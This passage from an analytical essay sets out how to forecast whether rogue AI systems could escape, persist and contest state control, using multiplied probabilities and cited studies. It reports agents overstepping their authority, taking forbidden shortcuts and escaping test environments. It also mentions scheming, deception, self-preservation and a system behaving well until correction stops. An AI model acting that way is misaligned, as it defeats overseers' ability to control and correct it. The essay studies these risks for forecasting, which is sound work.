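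Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, model incidents like the July intrusion into Hugging Face with a longer product, multiplying the chances that an agent takes a forbidden shortcut, gets out of its test environment, obtains usable access, keeps it and goes undetected. In their simulation, 2.5 per cent of runs with weak security ended in an outside incident, compared with 0.3 per cent with several layers of security. They assumed every input, so they ask readers to trust only the comparison. Layered security still came out best in all 300 trials in which they varied the model's coefficients by up to 25 per cent. That is a mild test, because the model assumes that each control reduces the risk, and because 25 per cent is small next to the thirtyfold difference between the forecasters above on a single term.

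### Which evidence bears on which term

Most of the direct evidence concerns escape, where the two forecasters differ least. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) splits the rate of successful unsanctioned actions into how often an agent attempts one and how often its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Halving either one halves the rate, so a company can lower the rate by isolating the agent better, without changing the model. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, the surroundings let an unsanctioned action take effect. The share may be so high partly because failed attempts are less likely to become public. None of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke examined recorded everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up from one attempt to the next.

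*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight traits that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It rated loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence and can't go into the formula as a probability. It included only two studies of autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions, and called that case "speculative". The studies covered models released up to mid-2025.

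None of the 19 studies reproduced real conditions well. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to do so for the most dangerous abilities, since nobody should release a self-copying system to test whether police can remove it. To estimate persistence, forecasters therefore have to rely on indirect evidence: how long computer worms have lasted, what it costs to run a copy, and how quickly hosts and authorities notice one. The speed of detection is harder to estimate for open models because people can run and modify them with little oversight, as Somani and colleagues point out.

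Evidence for the contest term comes from insurgencies, coups and crisis exercises, and from engineers who know whether a port or power company can work without its usual software. None of it involves a rogue AI system. This may still be the most useful evidence to improve, because a government can test its own backups without waiting for an AI system to escape.

### One attempt or many

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If all 100 succeed or fail together, the chance is still 1 per cent. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen. fs.blog's *Mental Model* quotes Tversky and Kahneman's example of a nuclear reactor, which may be quite likely to fail even if each essential part is very reliable, because it has so many parts.

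The probability for real attempts by AI systems will usually fall between the two figures. Bouke notes that agents can be correlated without communicating if they run on the same model, face the same task or work in the same environment. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that each of its copies then has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, while copies without the flaw never escape. Each attempt still has a 1 per cent chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is now about 10 per cent. Timing also matters, because a hundred attempts in one week leave defenders little time to learn from the first, whereas a hundred over ten years give defenders time to fix the flaw but also let agents pass on what they have learned.

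The persistence term can also include an unstated assumption about the number of attempts. Two forecasters may agree that any one escaped system has a 5 per cent chance of persisting. If one expects a single escape and the other expects 18 independent ones, the first will enter 5 per cent and the second 60 per cent. These are the figures in the table above, so the apparent disagreement about survival could be entirely about the number of escapes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, avoid this confusion by separately estimating how often a chain of events starts and how likely it is to run to the end.

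### Does splitting an event into steps make it look unlikely?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The AI systems in question are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works:

| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
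| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent by May 2022, a year after he first made the report public.

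Yudkowsky thinks such calculations usually come out too low, and calls the error the "multiple stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three objections. People don't revise their view of the world enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps lowers the product almost automatically. Yudkowsky's main example is the 2016 Republican nomination, which Donald Trump won. The forecaster Nate Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, and a 50 per cent chance at each would have given him less than a 2 per cent chance overall.

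The first objection is the most serious for the three-term formula. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to slow and rapid AI progress, and would use the sceptic's inputs in the slow case and the worried forecaster's in the rapid one. The chance of a contest is then the average of 0.025 and 17.1 per cent, or 8.6 per cent. Averaging each term first and then multiplying gives 72.5 per cent × 32.5 per cent × 15.5 per cent, or only 3.7 per cent. This second method leaves out the evidence that the earlier steps would provide about the speed of progress. If a system had escaped and survived for months, there would be a 96 per cent chance that progress had been rapid, so the last term should be 29 per cent instead of 15.5.

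This is a mistake in the inputs, and multiplication is still sound. Forecasters can avoid it by multiplying the probabilities of all the steps separately for each pace of progress, then averaging the products. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does something similar for cyberattacks. Its experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded and that the attacker's AI has a given benchmark score, which accounts for part of the correlation between steps.

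The objection about other routes applies more to Carlsmith's argument than to this formula. He accepts that his figure is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all of his steps, but contesting state control requires escape and persistence by definition. A forecaster can still underestimate the formula's terms by imagining too few routes, such as by considering only copies on rented servers and forgetting a system that a ministry installed and can no longer stop.

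Kaufman defends the method by pointing out that companies routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate what share of visitors will become customers, which he says works much better than guessing the total. But a company can count how many visitors complete each step, and nobody has such counts for rogue AI. Carlsmith warns that a direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen, so using fewer steps is not automatically safer. A forecaster can make both a step-by-step estimate and a direct one, and look for the reason if they differ widely.

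### How far should a mechanism move a base rate?

A mechanism such as copying is a reason to move an estimate away from its base rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought worried forecasters and sceptics together in 2023, the sceptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were useful for forecasting, and were more willing to change their minds after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The worried group gave theoretical arguments more weight.

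Converting probabilities to odds shows how large an effect a proposed mechanism must have to justify a forecast. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19, and 60 per cent is odds of 3 to 2. A forecaster who starts from a 5 per cent chance of persistence for ordinary malware and ends at 60 per cent for AI has multiplied the odds by 28.5. Multiplying them by four would give 17 per cent. A critic can then ask what evidence supports a factor of 28.5 rather than four.

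A mechanism deserves more weight if someone has measured its parts. For example, we know fairly well what hardware a copy needs, but not whether copies would stay united. Forecasters should also give equal attention to mechanisms that favour the state, such as its access to better hardware, and count each mechanism only once. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating an expert's judgement as a starting belief and updating it with each new test result. This suits terms with almost no data yet, such as persistence.

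### Do past rates still apply?

If AI capability doubles every few months, test results from a year ago describe systems much weaker than today's. The pace could also change. For example, if AI automated AI research, years of progress could be compressed into months. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of what might follow. People disagree about whether this would transform the economy.

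Historical rates are a better guide to how people and institutions behave than to what an AI system can do, because rates that depend on AI capabilities go out of date faster. Results on whether a model can take over a test network, for example, can become obsolete within months. The Conficker worm, by contrast, lasted because owners didn't clean their machines, and a better AI model does not make owners more or less careless.

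### Is loss of control only a matter of time?

Stix and colleagues argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that society will probably face a serious loss of control eventually. They expect AI systems to become more capable, and competition to push people to give them wider access and more permissions. This would lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, everything it needs to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People could create this state by installing AI in critical places, or an AI system could create it by getting around its limits.

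The trigger would be a malfunction, which could be misalignment or an ordinary fault. In one harmless example, older language models asked about a certain rare string of letters explained a completely different word. Even if researchers solved misalignment, they could not prove that such faults would never occur. Stix and colleagues conclude that, once society is vulnerable, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that most paths lead to loss of control.

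This conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the total risk passes 50 per cent after 69 years. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the total never reaches 5 per cent. A risk above zero in every year is therefore not enough to make the outcome almost certain. *The Playbook* gives no date or probability, so a ten-year forecast can't use it as an input. Its claim about "most paths" is also based on the number of branches on a diagram, and one branch may be far more likely than several others combined.

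A society counts as vulnerable only if a malfunction would be enough to cause loss of control, so part of the conclusion is built into the definition. It is uncertain whether people will let AI systems reach that point, and this depends partly on prevention. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents on ten kinds of ordinary work, such as cloud recovery, under pressure to reach a goal. The agents often overstepped their authority when their constraints were weakened and an unsafe option was available. Restoring the constraints eliminated the violations. People can therefore change the risk per deployment, at least with agents that do not set out to remove their constraints.

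Carlsmith expects that early failures could also lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He says this might not work for AI because capabilities may rise too fast for people to learn from failures, safer systems may cost more than their competitors, and a system with long-term goals may behave well until it no longer expects bad behavior to be corrected. EleutherAI, an AI research group, warns that people increasingly rely on AI to monitor AI, so if monitoring falls behind, they also lose the tools they need to catch up.

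The yearly risk could therefore fall or rise, and *The Playbook* is right that nobody can guarantee safety in advance. Stix and colleagues think planning, testing and monitoring may be able to keep a vulnerable society from losing control. They also count events as loss of control even if people can contain them at great cost. Their argument is so mainly a reason to raise the escape term for longer periods. It is much weaker evidence on whether an escaped system would survive a determined search or keep a government out of its own ports.

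### Making a forecast that others can check

A forecast should give a range for each term. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and an interval around it, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each term, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the sceptic's and the worried forecaster's inputs mark the ends of each range, and each term is equally likely to fall anywhere between them on a logarithmic scale. Nine in ten results would lie between about 0.09 and 5 per cent, with a median of 0.65 per cent and a mean of 1.3 per cent. Results near the extremes of 0.025 and 17 per cent would be rarer because all three terms would have to be near the same end of their ranges. If the terms tend to be high or low together, extreme results become more common and the mean rises.

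A forecaster who needs one number should use the mean, because it is the overall probability after accounting for uncertainty in the inputs. The forecast should specify the stage, state and period, and list observations that would change each term.

Existing lists of warning signs cover some terms of the estimate better than others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. All seven had already appeared in some form by February 2026, so another example would change a forecast little unless it was more serious or more widespread. The signs also cover only AI behaviour, while the contest term depends just as much on what a government can do.

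In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a way to choose better forecasting questions. They interviewed 24 experts and forecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and ranked these by how much the answer to each would be expected to change a forecaster's mind. A question about an event that would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Their questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, although only eight forecasters rated them. One of the best questions is whether AI systems will do something on the scale of limiting internet access for more than 10 per cent of a country's population for at least three months. To measure whether rogue AI systems are contesting state control, the question would also have to require that nobody can direct or stop them.

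Here are some possible observations for the three terms:

| Term | Would raise it | Would lower it | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | In an independent test, a model obtains its own weights, rents processors and starts a working copy without help | Developers repeat the 2026 searches of agents' records and find no unauthorised access to outside systems | End of 2027 |
| Persistence | Police still find running copies 90 days after first seizing an escaped system's servers | Cloud companies find most of the test agents that auditors hide on their servers within a day | End of 2028, or 90 days after the first seizure |
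| Contest | Attackers of any kind keep a utility's staff out of its control software for 30 days | Ports and power companies run for a week on backup systems during drills | End of 2028 |

Forecasters can decide in advance how much each observation would change their estimate. Suppose someone thinks the sceptic's 5 per cent for persistence and the worried forecaster's 60 per cent are equally likely to be right, which gives a starting estimate of 32.5 per cent. If authorities remove the first escaped system within weeks, the estimate for the next one should fall to about 21 per cent. If the first system is still running after months of searches, the estimate for the next one should rise to about 56 per cent.
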